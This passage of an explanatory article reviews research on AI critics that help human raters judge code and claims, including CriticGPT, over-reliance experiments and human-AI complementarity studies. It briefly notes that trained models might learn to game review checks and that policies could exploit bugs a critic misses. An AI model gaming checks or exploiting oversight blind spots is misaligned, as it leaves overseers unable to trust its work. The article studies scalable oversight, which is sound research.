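The summarization task left little room for improvement. In its 2022 announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, OpenAI acknowledges that summaries are not hard for people to judge and take only about ten minutes to evaluate. In a similarly titled forum post, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, someone who used to work with the team describes the test with planted flaws as the cleanest and the work as promising, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach works in practice.

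The researchers also found that their models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to name the flaw. This gap between detecting and naming flaws did not shrink in larger models. However, larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries contained fewer obvious faults. A critic model of the same generation as the model it reviews could therefore still be useful, at least for faults it can describe.

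### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT from the same GPT-4 starting point as the ChatGPT of the time. Both models are several generations out of date, so the results apply to GPT-4-era critics reviewing GPT-4-era code.

CriticGPT reads a request and a program, quotes parts of the program and comments on each. In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and warned that an attacker could get past the check using a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir-private`, or a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. It suggested comparing the paths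 with a different function, which would fix the problem with similar names but not the one with links, because that function also compares only the text of the paths. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files for reading only, which is hardly a fault here.

To train the critic, the researchers first needed programs with faults in them. They asked contractors to take answers that ChatGPT had given to real requests and insert subtle bugs. One such answer was a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

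`return [[] for _ in range(n)]`

A contractor changed it to

`return [[]] * n`

Both versions appear to return the same result, but the second repeats a single list *n* times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them. The contractor described the bug in writing, as if they had just found it while reviewing someone else's code.

The contractor then tried the program on an existing critic model, which was ChatGPT at first and later an early version of CriticGPT. The instructions asked for a bug that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, so a contractor whose bug was too easy had to think of a harder one. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but because of it the bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find.

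Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a seven-point scale:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem that doesn't exist?
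- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers and a reward model trained on the contractors' overall rankings. McAleese and colleagues say that most of the critic's training data came from altered programs, but their token counts imply a more even mix of about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

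### Why the bugs had to be known

Training a critic on human preferences could easily reproduce the problem the critic is meant to solve. A contractor who can't tell whether a program works may also be unable to tell whether a critique of it is right. They might then prefer the critique that sounds most expert, which would train the critic to sound expert.

Inserting a bug makes critiques easier to check because the contractor knows what to look for. Someone who has just replaced the list expression can see at once which of the four critiques mentions the repeated list. Without a known bug, the contractor would have to investigate every obscure claim and also notice any serious problem that the critiques missed. McAleese and colleagues add that many ordinary answers contain no serious fault, so critiques of them show little about how well a critic can find one.

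The contractors' ratings support this reasoning. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques were of ordinary answers that had received low ratings, but they agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug.

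The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons from unaltered programs, and these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors' inconsistent judgements of unaltered programs produced a poorer reward model. GPT-4 scored this test in place of people, so it is weaker evidence than the human evaluations.

Even when the bug is known, the contractor still has to decide whether a critique's other claims are true, and the overall ranking can still depend on taste. Contractors also tended to rate their own descriptions higher than other people did, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique to their own.

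### Searching for a longer or safer critique

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also to include false ones. The best balance may differ between uses, so McAleese and colleagues added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that can adjust the balance without training a new critic.

The search begins by making the critic open a quotation, which forces it to choose a passage of the program and comment on it. The critic writes four continuations, and the reward model picks the best two. The search then forces the critic to add at least one more quotation to each of these two, again in four versions, which gives eight new candidates. It keeps the best two and repeats the step twice more. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the search chooses the one with the highest value of

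$$\text{score} = R + \lambda H,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $H$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. Two made-up critiques show what the bonus does:

| | Reward $R$ | Passages $H$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 2.0 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Long critique | 1.2 | 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The search returns the short critique with the small bonus and the long critique with the large one, even though the reward model scores the long one lower. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the one averaging four for most of their results.

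Settings that produced more comprehensive critiques also produced more false or trivial complaints. Running the same search with ordinary ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive but never very accurate, so the specialised training still mattered. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for collecting preference data. To find out, they would have to collect a dataset and train a model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

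### How people and critics performed

The contractors who reviewed code for comparison came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult documentation and decline tasks, but declined only 4%. Although these conditions were far more generous than most raters get, the contractors caught many fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ChatGPT.

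McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why contractors caught fewer inserted bugs than the models did, and give three reasons in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments than the models. They sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, for example of a particular Python library. Some of the inserted bugs were also very hard to spot. The paper acknowledges that some people could surely outperform the models, but describes these contractors as representative of those producing OpenAI's training data.

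Contractors also preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. The contractors did not know who had written each critique and did not rate their own.

Contractors had picked bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, which made the comparison harder for models. But CriticGPT had trained on thousands of bugs of the same kind, which gave it an advantage over people. ChatGPT had no such training and still did better than the contractors, so that training can't explain all of CriticGPT's lead over them.

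Specialised training improved the critic efficiently. By a rough extrapolation, a model trained with the ordinary ChatGPT recipe would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in the first stage of training to match CriticGPT's detection rate on inserted bugs, even without the search.

The team again compared recognising a flaw with describing it, this time by training separate models to classify whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Written critiques can therefore identify bugs that a verdict misses, whereas in the summary experiment verdicts generally did better than critiques.

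### Contractors working with the critic

In another experiment, contractors received a critique written by CriticGPT and could change it as they liked. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, but edited them less often and seldom added their own.

On natural bugs, these teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but included fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks because contractors removed some of the false claims. Contractors working alone made the fewest false claims. At a given rate of false claims, the teams' critiques were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's at any search setting.

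Contractors contributed mainly by filtering the critic's list of reported bugs. They did not remove every false claim, and a rater who believes a hallucinated bug may reject a correct program.

Some claims are hard to check even when they point to a specific line. CriticGPT criticised an encryption program for importing its library under the wrong name and for ignoring a tag that detects tampering. According to the paper's caption, at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but the caption doesn't identify which one. A rater who doesn't know the library would have to look up both claims, which requires some understanding of encryption.

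### What the 63% figure compares

Descriptions of CriticGPT often mention that people preferred its critiques 63% of the time, but the original sources use this figure for two different comparisons. The paper's abstract compares model-written critiques with human ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the accompanying announcement, compares CriticGPT's critiques with ChatGPT's. Both are right, because the two results happen to be almost identical. A table in the paper's appendix gives the exact figures, all for natural bugs:

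| Preferred critique | Compared with | Preference rate | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The intervals are about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals. Even at double the width, all three stay above 50%, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

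The last row is the source of OpenAI's claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred their critique 60% of the time, not that they found 60% more bugs or chose the correct program more often. The preference rate is slightly lower for the teams than for CriticGPT alone, though the intervals overlap. These figures therefore give no sign that contractors liked a critique better after a person had worked on it, even though the person had removed false claims.

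Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' 63% of the time on natural bugs, compared with more than 80% on inserted ones. The natural bugs came from answers that a rater had already marked down, with a clear explanation of the problem. They were less severe on average, easier for people to catch, and different from the bugs that CriticGPT had trained on. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. It did better than a version of ChatGPT whose amount of training was closer to its own, so training on inserted bugs still helped it with natural ones.

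Neither collection includes natural bugs that raters overlook, which are the faults that matter most for preference data. The natural collection contains only bugs that a rater found, and contractors deliberately created the bugs in the other collection.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

To get closer to testing overlooked faults, the team ran CriticGPT, without the search, on many ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

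It would be easy to conclude that critiques made raters four times as likely to notice an error, but the two figures cover different sets of answers. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The 6% comes from a separate replication, and the paper doesn't describe any similar selection for it. If CriticGPT flagged a share $f$ of all "flawless" answers, the reviews marked down $0.24f$ of the total. The result depends heavily on $f$, which the paper doesn't report:

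| Share of answers that CriticGPT flagged | Share of all "flawless" answers marked down |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 24% |

If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, it led to no more corrections than a second unassisted rating of every answer would have, but it would still have saved effort. Among 1,000 answers, contractors would have found 60 problems by reviewing 250 instead of all 1,000. The researchers also found that they could improve the yield by starting with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores.

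The audit also does not independently establish which answers were wrong. A contractor who marks down an answer after reading a critique may have confirmed a real error or believed a hallucinated one. A fairer test would take only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, show the critique to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and check a sample of the reviewers' verdicts against expert judgements.

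Most of the answers contained no code, so the 24% can't serve as an estimate of how many approved programs are broken. A critic trained on programs apparently found problems in other kinds of text too. The audit does show that raters had called hundreds of answers "flawless" that other raters considered seriously flawed after reading a critique.

### Whether critiques improve the choice itself

The CriticGPT paper's one direct test of whether critiques help raters choose the better program was mostly negative, even though finding more bugs should help them choose. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some saw a critique of each solution, but the critiques didn't significantly improve their choices.

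This experiment most closely resembles ordinary preference rating, because people chose between two answers, and a test suite established which was right. It used an early critic and only one critique per solution, without the search, so it may underestimate the final CriticGPT. The researchers suspect that the critic was also at a disadvantage in computing power. They had to let ChatGPT try many times to get a correct solution to a hard enough problem, but the critic had only one attempt at finding the fault in the failing solution.

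Together with the comparison experiment on summaries, this leaves the benefit of critiques for preference pairs unproven. The positive results concern lists of problems in a single answer. A critic can add many correct problems to such a list without changing which of two programs the rater prefers, for example if it finds minor faults in both but misses the bug that makes one worse.

The programs were also far shorter than much of the code that models write today. McAleese and colleagues report that altered answers averaged 396 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code, and that 95% had fewer than about 660. The researchers kept only the largest block of code in each answer, without the surrounding explanation. They did not test projects with several files, or bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of a program. Such bugs would be harder for a critic to describe by quoting one passage,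 and harder for a rater to confirm.

The paper assumes that better labels would lead to a better policy. Testing this would mean collecting preference data with and without critiques, training a policy on each dataset and comparing the programs the two policies write, which the team considered too expensive. They acknowledge that critics could add consistent biases of their own, which could make the trained policy worse even if raters catch more bugs. For example, if a critic regularly overlooks one kind of error, every rater who relies on it may miss that error too.

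OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its labelling process. The team did not release its dataset, which consisted of data used to train ChatGPT. Outside researchers therefore cannot repeat the experiments on the same programs, but they have since built and tested other code-review models.

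## When AI help misleads the rater

A rater who couldn't tell whether a program worked must now decide whether a critique of it is right. Sometimes that is easy, as with the note that Program A returns 0 when every reading is below zero. But suppose a critique of Program B, which works, says that "starting from the first reading is unsafe, because the loop then counts that reading twice". The loop may process the first reading twice, but this can't change the maximum. A rater who doesn't see why may reject the only program that works.

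An AI critic can mislead a rater by reporting a hallucinated bug that the rater accepts as real. It can also mislead without making a false claim. If it points out no problems in a broken program, the rater may take that as evidence that the program works and skip a test they would otherwise have run.

A harder problem arises when the critic and the policy make the same mistakes. Developers often build both from the same model. If that model has learned something false about a library, the policy may write a program that relies on the error, and the critic may approve the program for the same reason. The critic's approval then looks to the rater like independent confirmation.

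### How many false reports a rater can afford to believe

Take 100 answers, of which 30 are faulty. The numbers here are invented. Working alone, a rater misses 15 of the faulty answers and, for simplicity, never rejects a sound one. With a critic, the rater misses only 6, but the critic also reports bugs that don't exist in 28 of the 70 sound answers. The outcome depends on how many of those false reports the rater believes:

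| | Faulty answers accepted | Sound answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| With critic, believes a quarter of false reports | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| With critic, believes half of false reports | 6 | 14 | 20 |

If the rater believes a share $b$ of the false reports, the total number of errors is $6 + 28b$. The critic prevents 9 errors, so it stops being useful when $b$ reaches $9/28$, or about 32%.

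This limit is lower if the rater trusts the critic when it reports no fault. Suppose the critic names the fault in 20 of the 30 faulty answers, and the rater would find 4 of the other 10 unaided. If the rater stops looking whenever the critic reports nothing, the rater misses those 4 too. The critic then prevents only 5 errors, and the break-even point falls to 18%.

The limit also falls as the policy improves. With only 10 faulty answers in 100 and the same detection rates, the critic prevents 3 errors but reports false bugs in 36 sound answers. If the rater believes more than about 8% of those false reports, the critic causes more errors than it prevents. An unchanged critic that improved the labels for an older model could therefore make them worse for a newer one.

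The count treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though one may be worse than the other. It also assumes that raters judge each answer separately. In a preference pair, a false report about the working program does no harm if the rater also sees a convincing and correct report about the broken one. The CriticGPT study showed that contractors delete some false claims, but it did not show what share of the remaining ones would change a rater's choice.

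### When explanations are convincingly wrong

People over-rely on an AI system when they follow its advice even where they would have done better without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that raters who receive a persuasive explanation with an answer will always defer to the AI. The most detailed experiments on over-reliance used factual claims, not code.

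Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations shown in some of the conditions after receiving ten relevant Wikipedia passages. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

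Overall, the explanations looked like a success. Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with an explanation, and reading an explanation took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The picture changes when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
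| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Adding the passages did not reliably fix this, although participants spent time reading them. Participants who spotted a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, which better models will probably do less often.

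In the table, people scored 8 points higher with the explanation than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences stayed fixed, the explanation would help more than the passages overall only if ChatGPT were right more than about 70% of the time. A critic could exceed 70% accuracy on average and still fall well below it on subtle bugs.

Showing participants arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but participants then had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. In one case, it supported the claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers by simply stating that he did, when he actually ranked fifth.

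### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared forms of help in more detail in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

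The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because people have the most to contribute there. They assigned raters to ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

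Showing raters the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly raised their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score caused over-reliance even without the reasoning, although the interface warned that the verdict could be wrong and the confidence scores for these sentences were low. A verdict on its own had no statistically clear harmful effect. Two full explanations for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored them.

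By a later round, raters' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score now reduced accuracy overall. A developer who tests a critic on new raters may therefore measure a benefit that disappears as they gain practice.

In code review, the closest equivalent of a quotation is probably an input that makes the program fail. The rater can try it and see the result without trusting the critic's reasoning. Only calling a loop "unsafe" is closer to giving a verdict. These experiments don't show whether the distinction matters as much for code.

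Looking things up doesn't always correct a mistaken first impression. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a GPT-4 model was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Raters of a well-known model probably also start out expecting it to be right most of the time.

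### The same problem in code review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment on code. The researchers inserted 48 problems into 12 small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. Twenty-nine developers, nearly all working professionals, did 72 reviews. They did some without help and started others from a review that ChatGPT (GPT-4) had written. For the rest, the researchers supplied a review that pointed out every inserted problem and told participants that a tool had generated it.

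Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported, but many of those reports may have been correct, so the figure alone doesn't measure over-reliance. Where developers commented is more informative, because those working without help commented on quite different parts of a program from one another, while those who started from an AI review mostly stuck to the lines it had flagged. Developers who started from an AI review found more minor problems than those working alone, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones.

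This would be expected if people treat the absence of a comment as a sign that the code is fine. It also fits the results for CriticGPT, where contractors seldom added problems of their own to the model's list. However, most of the inserted problems, such as those in documentation or structure, made the code harder to maintain, and only about 14 were functional defects. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect on serious bugs, in either direction.

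The complete reviews saved no time compared with working alone, because developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. AI reviews didn't make developers more confident either. A team that introduces critiques to make rating cheaper should not assume that raters will work faster.

More explanation doesn't always make people follow an AI code reviewer more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real changes to a Python project, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants trusted the system most when it gave review comments and explained them beside the relevant code, but they agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when it gave only the comments. The researchers suggest that the extra explanation may have prompted people to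 question the advice. Because agreeing with the AI isn't always correct, the result doesn't show which kind of explanation led to better decisions.

Evidence from working teams is mixed. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred starting from an AI review to consulting the AI on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of developers were often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower, and 56% reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that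 others were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to close on average. These developers did not accept everything the AI suggested, but unlike many raters, they knew their own projects and had to deal with the consequences of their reviews.

### Code reviewers after CriticGPT

By late 2025, OpenAI had moved from critics of short answers to a reviewer for whole software projects. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it as part of the programming models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected developers to stop using a reviewer that raised too many.

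They want each reported bug to maximise the expected value

$$P(\text{correct})\,S - V - P(\text{incorrect})\,F,$$

where $S$ is the cost that a correct report saves, $V$ is the cost of checking the report, and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm. A report is then worth making only if its probability of being correct exceeds $(V+F)/(S+F)$. Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would cost an hour later is worth reporting if it is at least 21% likely to be real. For a bug that would cost only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. Even a correct complaint can have negative value if it is trivial, such as a spelling mistake in a comment in someone's private notebook.

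The earlier count shows why the same preference could suit raters. With a hypothetical, more cautious critic, the rater would miss 9 faulty answers instead of 6, but the critic would report false bugs in only 7 sound answers instead of 28. If the rater believes half of the false reports, the cautious critic leads to 12.5 errors on average and the original to 20. The original leads to fewer errors only if the rater believes fewer than one in seven of the false reports.

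Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for automatic checks that score programs during training. They aim to catch as many errors as possible and can tolerate false alarms, because no person has to read them. Critiques for preference data fall between the two cases because they affect training, but only through a rater they can mislead.

Most earlier code reviewers saw only the lines a change added or removed, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast but hides how the change affects the rest of the project. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the OpenAI team gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Repository access and running code therefore eased the trade-off between missing bugs and inventing them that had limited CriticGPT.

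OpenAI reports that developers using its own code reviewer changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of the reactions they left on comments were positive. These figures measure whether developers found comments worth acting on. A developer may act on a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one that isn't worth the effort. The figures also leave out bugs the reviewer didn't mention.

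That gap matters because the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's comments on code from Codex with its comments on code from people. Developers acted on 46% of the comments on Codex's code and 53% of those on human-written code, which the team considers similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. But the comparison misses any bug that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing, because the reviewer makes no comment on it. The team acknowledges that no clean direct measurement exists. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also lost accuracy faster on model-written code than on human-written code when it had less computing power.

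They name over-reliance as a serious risk, since teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In a talk on the same work, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz adds that models might learn to game the checks. A policy trained with labels from critic-assisted raters would face similar pressure, because bugs that the critic misses would reduce its reward less.

### Critiques of critiques

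If a rater can't judge a critique, another AI-written critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators with university degrees. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions in English, Chinese, mathematics and reasoning, not code.

In the first experiment, people wrote everything. Some answered the questions, others compared two answers and gave their own verdict, and others compared two of those comparisons. On ordinary mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then 90.6%, while the time each person took changed little.

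Each later stage builds on earlier people's work, so it is fairer to compare it with a vote that takes about the same total effort. Voting among the first round of critiques reached 86.6% in mathematics, 4 points below the critiques of critiques. In the other four subjects, the gap was between zero and 2.6 points. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from combining several people's work, which a vote can also do.

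The second experiment is closer to rating AI answers. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model answered harder questions in mathematics and English, criticised their own answers, and criticised those critiques. People then gave a verdict after seeing part of this chain:

| Human accuracy after seeing | AI answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
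| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Critiques improved accuracy in three of the four cases, but adding critiques of critiques reduced it in three. With 64 questions per task, one question changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the results promising, mainly because people were usually more accurate than the AI output they had just read. The table contains little evidence that critiques of critiques helped.

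When models carried out every step themselves and both answers were wrong, the critic reached the right answer only 13.6% of the time with Google's Gemma 2 9B and 1.1% of the time with Qwen2.5 14B. Further rounds of criticism did no better.

### Whether a person still adds accuracy

As critics improve, a developer might ask whether to keep the human rater. A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

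Jain and colleagues got around this by giving people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure and using the AI's verdict for the rest. Accuracy over the whole collection rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters saw quotations. People therefore still improved on a stronger AI's accuracy, although they judged only about 15% of the sentences.

Later attempts to extend this approach were less successful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions, and they did not often correct its errors.

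In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, the most common verdict among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Choosing the correct verdict whenever the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

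AI help made raters much less able to correct the models' mistakes, because they started to make the same ones. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini instead divided the task into steps and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

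The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the changes. The assistants also had no web search, which the models used when tested alone on two of the collections, so raters sometimes received worse advice than those models would have given. Still, Si and colleagues found the same pattern, and it would not have shown up in overall accuracy in either study.

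Replacing the person with a second model would make the errors less independent. In the same data, unaided raters' errors correlated at 0.41 with the models' errors, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. But developers also need a way to tell when the person is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using either the person or the model, whichever was more accurate.

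One suggestion is to ask raters for a verdict before showing them the AI's advice. When raters judge programs, this would at least record which bugs they found unaided and whether the AI's critique led them to abandon a correct verdict.

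## Specialist raters, running the code and automatic tests

Besides giving raters critiques, developers can hire raters who know more about code, let raters watch the program run, or replace their judgement with an AI judge or an automatic test. Each of these changes deals with a different cause of error.

### Recruiting people who can read code

Hiring specialists is meant to stop people from judging programs they don't understand. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia did this for a public collection of about 40,000 preference pairs, of which 8,857 concern code. Scale AI, which supplies raters, recruited people who had worked in software engineering for the code pairs and people with relevant degrees for the science pairs. The code answers averaged about 2,100 characters and covered 14 programming languages.

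The other raters had to flag and skip any task that required them to write or understand non-trivial code, and to skip any task where either answer contained such code. This rule has the advantage that it doesn't depend on raters knowing their own limits, because the developers in the CodePrefBench study never reported low confidence and OpenAI's contractors declined only 4% of their tasks.

The rule doesn't cover every case in which a rater lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. Computing questions that need no code, such as why an installation fails or how Python differs from C++, stayed with the general raters, even though a wrong explanation can be as hard to spot as a bug. None of the listed reasons for skipping a task applies to a software engineer who encounters an unfamiliar library or a security question.

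Under the guidelines, code raters should also consider whether a program has enough comments and follows an established style. The guidelines rank correctness above clarity, but a rater who misses a fault will still choose partly based on the comments. Raters could search the web to check claims, but Nvidia barred them from using AI tools.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence

Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they could not record a tie. If any rater judged both answers invalid, the team removed the pair. For the remaining pairs, the team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart.

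The remaining ratings of code had a weighted kappa of 0.897. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighted version counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering.

The filtering alone can produce a high kappa. If three raters ignored the answers and each picked one of the six ratings at random, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would lie within two points of each other, so 28% of the pairs would pass the filter. The weighted kappa for those pairs would be about 0.8. Nvidia's raters surely did better than this, but the kappa is poor evidence of it. The share of pairs that the filter removed would be more informative.

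The filter can also discard the rating from the only person who found the bug. If four raters give a broken program 2, 2, 2 and 1 points, and a fifth notices the bug and gives it −3, the average of all five is 0.8, a slight preference for the broken program. The filter keeps only the three 2s, which makes the recorded preference stronger. If only three people had rated the pair and one of them had found the bug, the pair would have been removed because they disagreed.

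The strength of the ratings may depend on which company manages the raters. Raters from Scale AI mostly rated one answer "better", while those from Translated, which supplied raters for other languages, more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements, although the requests also differed between the two groups.

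The reward models trained on this collection provide better evidence that the labels are useful. The best of them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which pairs right answers with wrong ones, and the researchers reported an improvement of about 10 points over earlier reward models. But the researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, a capable model that was already good at code. The score also covers chat and safety, and it doesn't separate the effect of specialist raters from that of more and newer data.

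Specialists are also expensive. The three developers in CodePrefBench needed 23.4 person-minutes per pair between them, and Nvidia used up to five people.

### Letting raters see the program run

Running the code helps a rater who can read a program but can't picture what it will do. *BigCodeArena* describes a public website where a user asks for a program, receives answers from two unnamed models, and can try both programs before voting. The site shows the results only after both programs have finished, so that a quick answer gains no advantage. Users can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again.

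They then vote for one of the answers, a tie, or "both bad". The last option keeps a broken program from entering the data as a winner just because the other one was worse.

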